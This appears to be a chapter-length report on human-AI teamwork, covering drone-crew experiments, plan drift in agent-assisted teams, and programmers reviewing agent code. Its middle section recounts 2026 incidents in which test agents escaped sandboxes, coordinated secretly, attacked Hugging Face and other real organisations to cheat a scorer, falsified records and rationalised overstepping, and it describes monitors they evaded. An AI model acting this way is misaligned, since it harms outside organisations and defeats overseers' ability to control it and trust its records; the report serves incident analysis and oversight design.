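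Thirty teams took part, ten in each of three conditions, and each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. The pilot was the software in one condition, a volunteer as inexperienced as the rest of the crew in another, and an experimenter in the third. The experimenter knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. The scores below start from 1,000 and fall with mistakes and delays.

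| Average score | Software pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot alone | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |

Teams with the software scored slightly higher than teams with an inexperienced pilot on the first row, but the difference was not statistically significant. The software teams did significantly worse on the other two rows. Teams with an expert did best on every measure, which suggests that one member who manages the flow of information well can help the other two perform better. But the expert also flew better, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of flying skill from that of managing information.

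Tests with software partners were a poor guide to how the software pilot would do with human ones. In 120 test runs with simple programs in the other two seats, it averaged 889 points, more than the human pilots later scored. With people in those seats, it averaged 608. In four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it in the proper form. The researchers replaced those missions' scores with statistical estimates, so the breakdowns alone probably don't explain the drop.

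### Volunteering information and waiting to be asked

Team researchers call volunteering information "pushing" and requesting it "pulling." Crews with the software pilot pulled more than they pushed. The all-human crews did the opposite, and their pushing was associated with better performance.

The software could request what it needed to fly the aircraft, but it had little information on what the navigator and photographer needed, or when. Cooke's group thinks this also changed how the people behaved, because one passive member can lead the rest of a crew to wait for questions. The templates may have contributed, since people are less likely to mention something a template has no place for.

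Requests work well in routine flight, when everyone knows what comes next and can tell what is missing, but they work badly when something unexpected happens, because people can't ask for information they don't know they lack. Suppose the photographer's picture is blurred and she needs another pass. The pilot cannot see the picture, so has no reason to ask about it and turns towards the next target. The photographer has to speak up without being asked. The ambulance dispatcher was in the pilot's position when the nearest hospital stopped admitting patients and the message was in a panel she had not opened.

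A good teammate must also choose what information to volunteer, which requires a model of what the others are doing. Such a model is harder to build into software than a rule for requesting a missing altitude.

People may also communicate differently because they believe a teammate is a machine. In an earlier experiment with 20 crews, Cooke and her colleagues told half of them that their pilot was synthetic, although every pilot was a human volunteer. Those crews gave the pilot more suggestions, liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload in later missions. They also planned less and handled targets less efficiently. When asked afterwards, 90 per cent of them said they had suspected that the pilot was human, but the question itself revealed the deception, so the true share is unknown. The differences between the groups suggest that at least some believed what they were told.

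The group also measured how predictable each crew's messages were by recording who wrote in each minute of a mission. On an index from 0 to 100 per cent, an example crew with the software pilot scored 52, one with an expert pilot 47 and one with an inexperienced pilot 34. The researchers describe the software's crews as too rigid, the inexperienced crews as too erratic and the expert's crews as a workable middle. This fits the idea that a crew needs a routine it can depart from. But the rhythm may not have caused the better scores, again because the middle group had the best pilots.

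### Failed displays, failed agents and a hijacked pilot

A later experiment in the same simulator tested what crews do when the technology breaks. It used 22 crews, each with a human navigator and photographer. An experimenter in another room imitated the software pilot so that the pilot would fail as the researchers intended. The crews flew ten missions in two sessions, one to two weeks apart.

From the second mission on, the researchers introduced one display failure and one agent failure per mission. In a display failure, the photographer or pilot lost readings such as the aircraft's altitude and speed and had to get them from a teammate. In an agent failure, the pilot might repeat a question the humans had already answered, adjust its altitude for the wrong target, or fly on before the photographer had taken her picture. The team could recover from an agent failure only if somebody noticed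 it and sent the pilot the correct information in time.

The researchers then sorted the crews into three groups by their scores and the number of failures they had overcome, and counted volunteered and requested information per minute.

| Messages per minute | Nothing wrong | Display failure | Agent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered, best 8 crews | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Volunteered, middle 7 crews | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
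| Volunteered, weakest 7 crews | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Requested, best 8 crews | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Requested, middle 7 crews | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Requested, weakest 7 crews | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

The best crews volunteered far more information when the agent failed than when a display did, while the weakest crews volunteered nearly the same amount in both cases. Under pressure, the best crews both requested and volunteered more information, although the researchers had expected good crews to replace requests with volunteered information. The best crews volunteered about 1.5 items per request when nothing was wrong, but only about 1.3 during agent failures.

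Some of the rise in requests may be an artefact. The count included the pilot's messages, and in one of the agent failures the pilot repeated a question, which would raise the count whatever the humans did. Crews were also sorted by the number of failures they overcame, and overcoming a failure required the right message, so it is unsurprising that successful crews sent more such messages. However, the three groups did not differ in how many chat messages they sent overall, which suggests that the content of the messages mattered more than their number.

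In the tenth mission the crews also faced a simulated cyber-attack that hijacked the pilot, and they coped worse with it than with either kind of failure. In one of the two crews described in detail, all three members wrote more often during each problem, and the crew overcame every problem, including the attack. The other crew recovered only from the display failure. Its navigator took no part in the chat while the agent was failing, and during the attack its photographer either did not notice or did not anticipate what the others needed.

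Over the ten missions, crews overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the agent failures. A plausible reason is that a blank display is obvious to whoever is looking at it, while a misbehaving pilot still flies the aircraft and answers messages. A hijacked pilot is even harder to detect because the crew normally relies on the pilot's messages to learn what the aircraft is doing. The navigator or photographer would have to compare those messages with her own readings to detect the hijacking.

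The experiment cannot show how much of the difficulty was due to deception. The hijacking happened only once, in the busiest mission, after hours of work, and crews had no chance to practise handling it. The types of agent failure also changed from mission to mission, so the recovery rate may have fallen partly because later failures were harder to recover from.

People can also become less willing to give a machine information when something goes wrong. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues used the drone task to compare pairs of humans with pairs of a human and an "AI" played by a person. When conditions deteriorated, trust and the volunteering of information rose between humans but fell between humans and the supposed AI. Lower trust may be sensible if the AI has just made a mistake, but telling it less is risky while it still controls the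 aircraft, because it then has even less correct information to act on.

### An emergency team that felt less united and scored higher

*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) found that a team does not always do best when its members feel that they understand one another, as the results above might suggest. The study used a simulated city in which three players dispatch police, fire and hazardous-materials units to emergencies. A tanker collision, for instance, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck, and some events need the units in a particular order.

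The study compared four kinds of team, with ten teams of each: three humans, two humans and an AI, one human and two AIs, and three AIs. The 60 human players, recruited online, played five rounds of about five minutes. The AI had trained on 200,000 simulated runs using reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. It could send units to emergencies but could not use the chat.

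The all-AI teams scored highest. The mixed teams scored about 17 per cent lower, but still roughly twice as high as the all-human teams. Whether a mixed team had one AI or two made no significant difference to its score.

After the last round, the human players rated their "perceived team cognition", meaning how well their team shared knowledge, trusted one another and interacted. The ratings averaged 75 out of 100 in all-human teams, 44 in teams with one AI and 43 in teams with two. The mixed teams' ratings were thus about 42 per cent lower than the all-human teams'. The abstract reports a fall of 58 per cent, but that figure is the mixed teams' ratings as a percentage of the all-human teams'.

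McNeese and colleagues conclude that perceived team cognition did not predict performance. In their regression, however, teams that rated their interaction more highly scored lower. But the regression pooled all 30 teams that included a human. The all-human teams cluster at high ratings and low scores, and the mixed teams at low ratings and high scores. A line fitted through both clusters slopes downwards even if, within each cluster, teams with higher ratings scored better. Testing whether feeling united helps would require comparing teams of the same composition, and ten per composition is a small sample for that.

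The survey's wording also partly explains the low ratings. It included statements such as "My teammates consistently demonstrate effective listening skills," which a player could hardly say of a teammate that had no means of listening or replying.

The task probably explains why silence did so little harm. All the players could see the events, the units each event still needed, and the location of every unit on a map. A human could infer the AI's intentions by watching its trucks, and the AI received the same information as data. In the drone simulator, each member had facts that the others could not see, and the researchers deliberately caused failures. A silent teammate is much less of a problem when it is working as designed and a shared display already provides the information the team needs.

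The all-human teams also scored worst on team situation awareness in the experiment, while the other three compositions did not differ significantly. Teams were scored on whether the right units arrived in the right order and close together. The drone researchers likewise credited a crew with awareness if it overcame a problem. Both measures judge awareness by results, so they cannot distinguish a team that understood the situation from one that was lucky, as Endsley's technique of freezing the simulation and asking questions can.

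### How language models confirm understanding

Today's language models don't have the drone pilot's trouble with ordinary English. They can read a badly typed message without a template and answer it fluently. But this fluency removes a warning sign, because a clumsy reply may make a person suspect a misunderstanding.

People usually confirm that they understand each other as they talk. If a manager asks a colleague for "last year's figures", the colleague may ask whether she means the calendar or the financial year, or say "the audited ones, right?" Linguists call such moves grounding acts because they build common ground. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper by Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), cites a 2024 study by Omar Shaikh and colleagues in which language models wrote turns in existing dialogues. The models produced fewer grounding acts than humans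 and appeared to take common ground for granted.

Lindley and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which models still failed to ask clarifying questions and were inconsistent about stating their assumptions. Some cleared up an ambiguous word but missed a deeper disagreement about the task. In the example above, a model might find out which year the manager means but not that she wants the figures so she can decide whether to close a branch. These results suggest that the problem outlasted the 2024 models, but they include no rate to compare with the earlier one, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed.

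A count of grounding acts does not measure understanding. A developer could train a model to begin every reply with "Just to confirm", and the count would rise even if the model's next action was still based on a wrong assumption. A better test would give the person and the model slightly different versions of a task and check whether they discover the difference through conversation before either acts on it.

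Language models can ask useful questions when people set them up to do so. One team studied by Lindley and colleagues, a small group of scientists working with biological data, had its agent ask structured questions one at a time before it wrote any analysis code. The team often answered together, and one question drew three different answers from three members. Working from the same shared files had not revealed the disagreement.

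People also contribute to the gap. Lindley and colleagues cite research showing that users give AI models infrequent and poor feedback. If a user corrects a wrong figure in her own copy without telling the agent, the agent may still be working from the misunderstanding that produced the error.

### A plan that outlives its meaning

Over months, teams rely less on conversation and more on stored documents. Many now keep goals, plans and meeting notes in a shared repository, a versioned store of files that both people and software agents can read. Lindley and colleagues argue that a repository is not enough to ensure that information reaches the member who needs it, because a file can stay the same while its importance to the work changes.

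The researchers studied the scientists, a machine-learning research team and their own group at Microsoft, and they describe what happened in each as a cycle. Members *build* a common basis for their work and *act* on it, their interpretations *drift* apart, and they *rebuild* the common basis before going on.

The machine-learning team went through the whole cycle repeatedly. Members built a common basis by writing quarterly objectives and planning two-week sprints. They then worked separately, some using agents to write code and analyse data. They told the researchers that they could all believe they were pursuing the same objective while differing subtly over priorities, what would count as success or what to do next. Because nobody disagreed openly, these differences often went unnoticed until the next meeting, where members went over what had happened and rebuilt a common interpretation.

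Suppose a team's written objective is to make its model evaluations twice as fast. One engineer tries to halve the computing time, and another tries to halve the time people spend reading the results. Both are following the document. After a week, the team discovers that the evaluations are measuring the wrong thing and agrees in a meeting to fix that first. Everyone in the room knows that speed can wait, so nobody edits the document. The next morning an agent opens it, finds a clear, correctly formatted objective, and writes several hundred lines of code to speed up an evaluation that the team intends to replace.

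The agent has retrieved the file correctly, but the objective in it has been superseded, and only the people who attended the meeting know that. In the real team, members seldom wrote down why they had decided something. Anyone who missed a meeting usually caught up by talking to a colleague, which also left no record for an agent. Members also reported that agents increased the team's output and so widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood.

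The authors' own repository shows that recording more does not solve this. Before a meeting with an engineering group, they wrote a file saying that its purpose was to demonstrate their technology and explore working together. One agent helped them turn the file into a detailed plan, and another generated a presentation from the plan. The two files were current while the team was preparing, but soon afterwards they were likely to be only a record of past work. They stayed in the repository, where an agent preparing another meeting could still read them as instructions.

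By then the repository also held 186 meeting transcripts, so the agents had access to any change of mind recorded there. But they consulted the goals and plans first, and people could not easily tell which material an agent was using. Lindley and colleagues also cite a 2026 test of context files, which give coding agents background on a project. The files raised the cost of running the agents without generally improving their success.

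The target record at Minab was outdated because the building had changed. A plan can become wrong even when nothing in the outside world changes, because the people who wrote it now want something else. A new satellite picture could correct the target record, but only the people who hold an intention can report that it has changed. An expiry date would have caught the meeting plan, whose purpose ended on a known day, but not the superseded objective, which was a week old.

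Some drift is useful, because the two engineers might learn more by trying both interpretations than by settling on one at the start, provided that each knows what the other is doing. Lindley and colleagues therefore suggest that teams rebuild shared understanding at "consequential moments" rather than resolve every difference. These are moments when somebody is about to act on a document whose status is uncertain, and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. A handover between colleagues is a typical case. The scientists found that generated code often showed the next person what the team had done but not why.

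This is qualitative evidence from very few people. The study of the scientists focused on four participants, the study of the machine-learning team focused on seven, and in the third setting the researchers studied themselves. They used AI to help analyse the interviews, then checked the themes against the original data. They describe the cases as illustrations, and nobody has yet tested whether the framework helps a new team. Human teams also lose track of their plans, and the study had no comparison team without agents, so it makes a good case that drift occurs in teams with agents but cannot show how much the agents add to it.

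### When the agent changes but its name does not

In an office, the agent may change as well as the work around it. A provider can replace the model behind a product, and a colleague can edit an agent's instructions or give it access to new files, all without changing the name on the screen. People keep the habits they formed with the earlier version.

An update that improves the agent can still make the team worse. In the earlier example, the radiologist was right on 80 per cent of images. Her software got half of the portable-machine images wrong, a fifth of the total, so she read those herself and accepted its answers on the rest, which were all correct. An update might make the software right on every portable image but on only 90 per cent of the others.

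| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90% | 92% |
| Radiologist and software, with her old habits | 96% | 88% |

The software's average has risen by two points, and the provider could truthfully advertise an improvement. But the radiologist still overrides it on the portable images, where it no longer makes mistakes, and accepts its answers on the others, where it now does. Her mental model was accurate until the update. If she knew what had changed, she could accept every answer and get 92 per cent. (The figures are again illustrative.)

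The same thing can happen with a stored plan. An office agent might stop and ask when a plan leaves out a deadline, so its users learn that they can leave gaps. After an update, it guesses the deadline instead. The same plan now leads to a different action, although the team's intention hasn't changed. If the agent doesn't ask, users may assume the plan was complete, as they reasonably could before the update.

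Lindley and colleagues describe two ways for a team to keep track of what an agent can do. The team can write down the agent's abilities, which makes them easy to look up, but the description may go out of date. Or members can learn the abilities by working with the agent, which keeps their knowledge closer to its real performance but hidden from newcomers. An unannounced update undermines both methods, because both rely on knowledge of the earlier version.

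When their AI pilot failed, the drone crews faced this problem on a shorter timescale. The pilot kept its role and its place in the chat while its behaviour changed, so the humans had to work out from a few odd actions that it no longer behaved as they expected. Their targets were only a few minutes apart, so a missed photograph soon showed that something was wrong. In an office, a changed agent may produce plausible work for weeks before anyone uses the faulty part and finds the error.

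A team could learn from a version number or a notice that the agent had changed, but not which of the team's habits were now mistaken. To find out, the team could keep a set of past tasks with known answers, including some on which it used to overrule the agent, and have the agent redo them after each update. The team would still miss changes in work that the set did not cover. Running the set on a schedule as well would help catch unannounced updates.

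## AI tests that reached real organisations in 2026

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers while the staff in charge believed the agents were contained. A changed office agent can do faulty work for weeks, but the damage usually stays in the office until somebody uses the work. The test failures happened at the act stage. Staff had set the task, and the agents then worked for hours or days without asking permission for each step, so staff most needed to know where those steps led.

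Before releasing a model, both companies measure how well it can attack computer systems to help decide what safeguards it needs. They switch off the usual safeguards for the test and rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the attacks from reaching real systems.

An agent that attacks a real organisation during a test may have misread its situation, or it may have understood it and gone beyond its task anyway. Either way, the attack can continue unnoticed only if the operators cannot see it or are not looking.

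### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them.

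The agents were OpenAI's. The table below draws on OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both published on 26 August. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew what |
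|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left one another messages on an internal service, and some reached the internet | Around 26 May, one OpenAI team observed both |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test run whose agents were using such a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and shut it down | The leaders of incident response did not realise that agents were communicating, or why it mattered |
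| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests, and agents reached the internet again | Staff had closed the routes they knew about |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th; OpenAI was unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | It knew that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
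| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff traced it to a test but saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files | The companies compared evidence, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

By 20 July each company had part of the explanation. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, and OpenAI had the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the keys in those files because an attacker had taken them.

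The alert on 19 July came from agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without it, OpenAI might have continued to treat the break-in as someone else's work.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several earlier warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Warnings look clearer in hindsight, but OpenAI had these signals before 11 July. The team that saw agents exchanging messages in May had information that the leaders of incident response still lacked in July, much as the ambulance dispatcher lacked the message about the closed hospital.

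Staff noticed the early July takeover, repaired the flaw behind it, rebuilt the service and told its developer. That would have been a good response if the only problem had been a fault in one piece of software. But OpenAI then restarted tests in which agents had the same reasons to look for a way out, and the agents found one within about a day. In terms of the three levels of awareness, staff saw what had happened but misjudged what it meant and what would follow.

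### What the agents' records show

In early coverage from late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents did not know they were hacking and were only completing a task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could check this claim against about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant every agent to work alone. Each agent's instructions were to break into a test program using one specific weakness, with a warning that the agent would fail if it used another. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group find a way to cheat on the test.

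The agents did have one important false belief. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, they went looking for information about the scorer. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the investigators' software classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. The false belief explains why the agents thought the attack would be useful, but not why they went ahead after recognising that it was not allowed.

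Impossible tasks gave the models a reason to cheat. No model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)). The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. If they are right, and only 22 per cent of tasks had no correct answer, models must have obtained some correct answers by other means even before anyone worried about cheating on this scale.

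The operators wrongly believed that the agents were cut off from the internet and from one another, and had unintentionally set tasks that nobody could complete.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises, and the records were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This was a weak independent check, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 7 per cent of the records, though the cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments. However, a reader biased in the agents' favour would be more likely to miss signs of knowing misconduct than to invent them, so the finding that the agents knew they were out of bounds is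 fairly secure, though the exact counts are less certain.

### What Anthropic's staff and models believed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records on 23 July. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. All four took place in tests built by an outside partner, and the July report names Irregular as the partner for the first three. In the tests, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

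A misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet, although staff at both companies believed it was offline and Anthropic had told the models so in their instructions. (In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, by contrast, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.) Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with its partner but does not explain in its July report what each side had assumed. Either company could have discovered the open connection by testing for it before the runs began.

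The models therefore started with a false belief they got from the staff, so their agreement with the staff was no evidence that the test was sealed. The models then behaved differently from one another.

| Model | What its record shows | Compared with the staff's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It recognised a company as real, but assumed that the exercise included it | Different: the model was right that the target was real and wrong that it had permission |
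| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong signs that they were real | The same, and false, if its statements can be taken at face value |
| Internal research model | It decided that it was on a copy of the internet, later recognised a target as real, and stopped | The same and false at first; then the model was right while staff were still wrong |
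| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not established, because Anthropic has not yet studied this run in the same depth |

Opus 4.7's error was partly excusable because the partner had given the fictional company a name that matched a real company's web address. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional company, it could still reach the real one. The research model's correct conclusion had no effect outside its own run because staff did not examine the record of it until 24 July.

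### Whether a correct picture would have stopped them

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It partly withdrew that view in a later assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on what the models said they believed.

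A model's "belief" can mean what it writes in its reasoning or what its actions depend on, and these can differ. To separate them, Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the original runs and edited the evidence the models saw. Correcting a false belief should stop an attack that the belief is causing. If the attack continues, the belief had little effect on it.

Opus 4.7 passed this test reasonably well. It went ahead with the attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Its misreading of what it was allowed to do was therefore a cause of its decision to attack.

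Mythos 5 did much worse. Early in its run, it wrote that the step it was considering would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then dismissed the concern, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Its actions affected 15 real systems. In the restarted runs, stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model were much more likely to recognise that the same computer output came from real systems when they were shown it one piece at a time, without the history of the run.

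Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. It is a failure of sensemaking, because the model kept its explanation even though the signs did not fit. But it is also hard to distinguish from exceeding one's scope, because the model kept its misreading only as long as it allowed the task to continue. Better information would not reliably correct such an error.

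The research model looked best in July because it had stopped the attack on its own. But it continued the attack in most of the restarted runs, so it may have stopped by chance.

The two companies also gave their agents different instructions. Anthropic's set no limit on where a model could search, so it is harder to say that its models exceeded their scope, although attacking a company they had recognised as real was reckless either way. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. That is plausible for Opus 4.7, which responded to clues about permission. OpenAI's agents had a clear rule about method and worked hard to get round it.

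### Delays of days and months

Anthropic could have discovered its incidents much earlier, because it kept the records. It acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it used automated reviews of a sample afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The July search of 141,006 runs found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. If staff review a random share *s* of the runs and recognise every break-in they see, they will find at least one of the six with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)⁶.

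| Share of runs reviewed (illustrative) | Probability of finding at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 98% |

Even the July search missed the fourth incident, because the software that selected records for it left some out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no further case of similar severity. This is only partly reassuring, because the reviewer was again a model from the same family as the models under review.

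OpenAI learned that its agents had taken part in the attack nine days after the attack began. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, and the fourth, in January, went unnoticed for at least six. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which supports the complaint.

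The affected organisations were not a dependable backup for detecting the intrusions. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed anything.

Once an operator knows about an incident, it still has to tell the people affected. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the access keys, and Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying the incidents. In Australia, an agent's access to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, reportedly occurred in June and was discovered in August, but the government heard of it only in September. If those dates are right, discovery took between one and three months, and notification may have taken up to two more. Better monitoring can speed up discovery, but how soon notification follows depends on who inside the company is responsible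 for it.

### What the companies changed

Both companies now monitor tests while they are running. Anthropic has built software that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The software blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning, mainly when staff used them for coding. It is extending this monitoring to training and testing, and aims to cover every model with access to tools and notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign.

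OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it improved the system after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the system would detect something unfamiliar. An alert also has to change what people do. Staff investigated the alert on 27 June, found the message board and let the run continue.

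For that reason, OpenAI's new rule on stopping may matter more than the extra alerts. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Someone now has to make the case for continuing a test, the reverse of the situation in June. The company is also documenting which team responds to such incidents and who has the authority to halt a run.

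Anthropic has asked its partners to confirm before each test that the sandbox is sealed and that the task can be solved. It also now wants instructions to say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The older wording is a factual claim, and when it was false it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as fake. The newer wording still applies even if somebody has left the connection open.

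Anthropic tested software that checks a model's reasoning after a run for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's mistaken argument that everything was simulated. A log of outside connections would have been an independent check, since it does not depend on what the model writes about them.

Newer models have improved but still need such checks. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The later models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

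Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an outside investigation of all four incidents, initially lasting eight weeks. METR may examine records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Interviews could help establish who at Anthropic thought that somebody else had checked the connection, which cannot be learned from the models' records.

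## Programmers checking an AI agent's work

OpenAI and Anthropic missed their agents' break-ins partly because nobody was looking at most of the records. Programmers who work with AI agents usually look at what the agent returns, so their experience shows whether looking is enough. A coding agent takes a request in ordinary language, edits the files, runs the program and reports that it has finished. The programmer's main remaining job is to review the code and decide whether it does what they asked for before anyone else relies on it.

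Researchers can also test whether a short program works by running it, whereas they often need a panel of specialists to score a radiologist's reading of a chest X-ray. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an agent's code and recorded how 36 people dealt with them.

### Hidden defects and visible failures

The participants all knew at least basic Python, a common programming language. They each completed six short tasks. For every task, they read a brief, asked the agent to write a single function, and ran a supplied set of automatic checks on the result. The researchers decided in advance what kind of code the agent would produce.

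| Agent's first version | Supplied checks | How a participant could find the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Pass | There was none |
| Hidden defect | Pass | Read the code closely, or test a case the checks left out |
| Visible failure | Fail | Read the comment beside the failed checks |

Every participant worked under each condition twice, in two rounds of three tasks, and saw their first-round results before starting the second round. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code. Participants could not move on until the code passed the checks, so they had to notice any failures the checks revealed.

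Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost no help in judging whether the code worked. It averaged 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked would have been a little more useful. Sixteen of them fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But people used the scale differently, so the ratings are little help in judging which of two programmers was more careful. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though some of the extra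 time must have gone into the repair. Heart rate, breathing and eye movements gave no reliable sign of whether a participant had caught the defect.

### A refund that disappears

One task was to add up what each club member owed. The total should include approved charges, leave out cancelled charges and subtract refunds. The defective version of the code treated refunds like cancelled charges and ignored them. The amounts below are illustrative.

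| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code | Reveals the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved charges of $40 and $20 | $60 | $60 | No |
| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $15 | $40 | $40 | No |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $15 | $25 | $40 | Yes |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 | Yes |

A programmer who runs only the first two tests sees two right answers but gets no evidence about refunds, and rerunning those tests won't provide any. Asking the agent to check the code might reveal the defect, but an agent that has misread the brief once may well misread it again, so its approval is a poor independent check.

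The third and last tests both reveal the defect, but the last is better. The third test's total of $40 looks reasonable unless the programmer has already worked out that it should be $25. In the last test, a $40 bill is obviously wrong because the customer has had a full refund.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the checking got in all 71 tasks. The 43 misses break down like this:

| Where the review stopped | Misses |
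|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for instance by rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect and did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Participants did something beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness explains few of the missed defects. Success depended on whether they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They fixed it in 26 of the 35 tasks where they did, and in only 2 of the other 36. In terms of situation awareness, five misses were failures of comprehension, because the wrong answer was on the screen and the programmer took it for a right one. In most of the other misses, the screen never showed any sign of the defect.

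The researchers judged by hand which actions were relevant to the defect, and two coders agreed on 75 per cent of a sample. Silent reading also leaves little trace in a log, so someone who studied the code carefully and still missed the defect could be counted in the second row.

### Which of the results to rely on

In interviews before the experiment, people said that a failure could jolt them into paying attention. One recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, this effect seemed to be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

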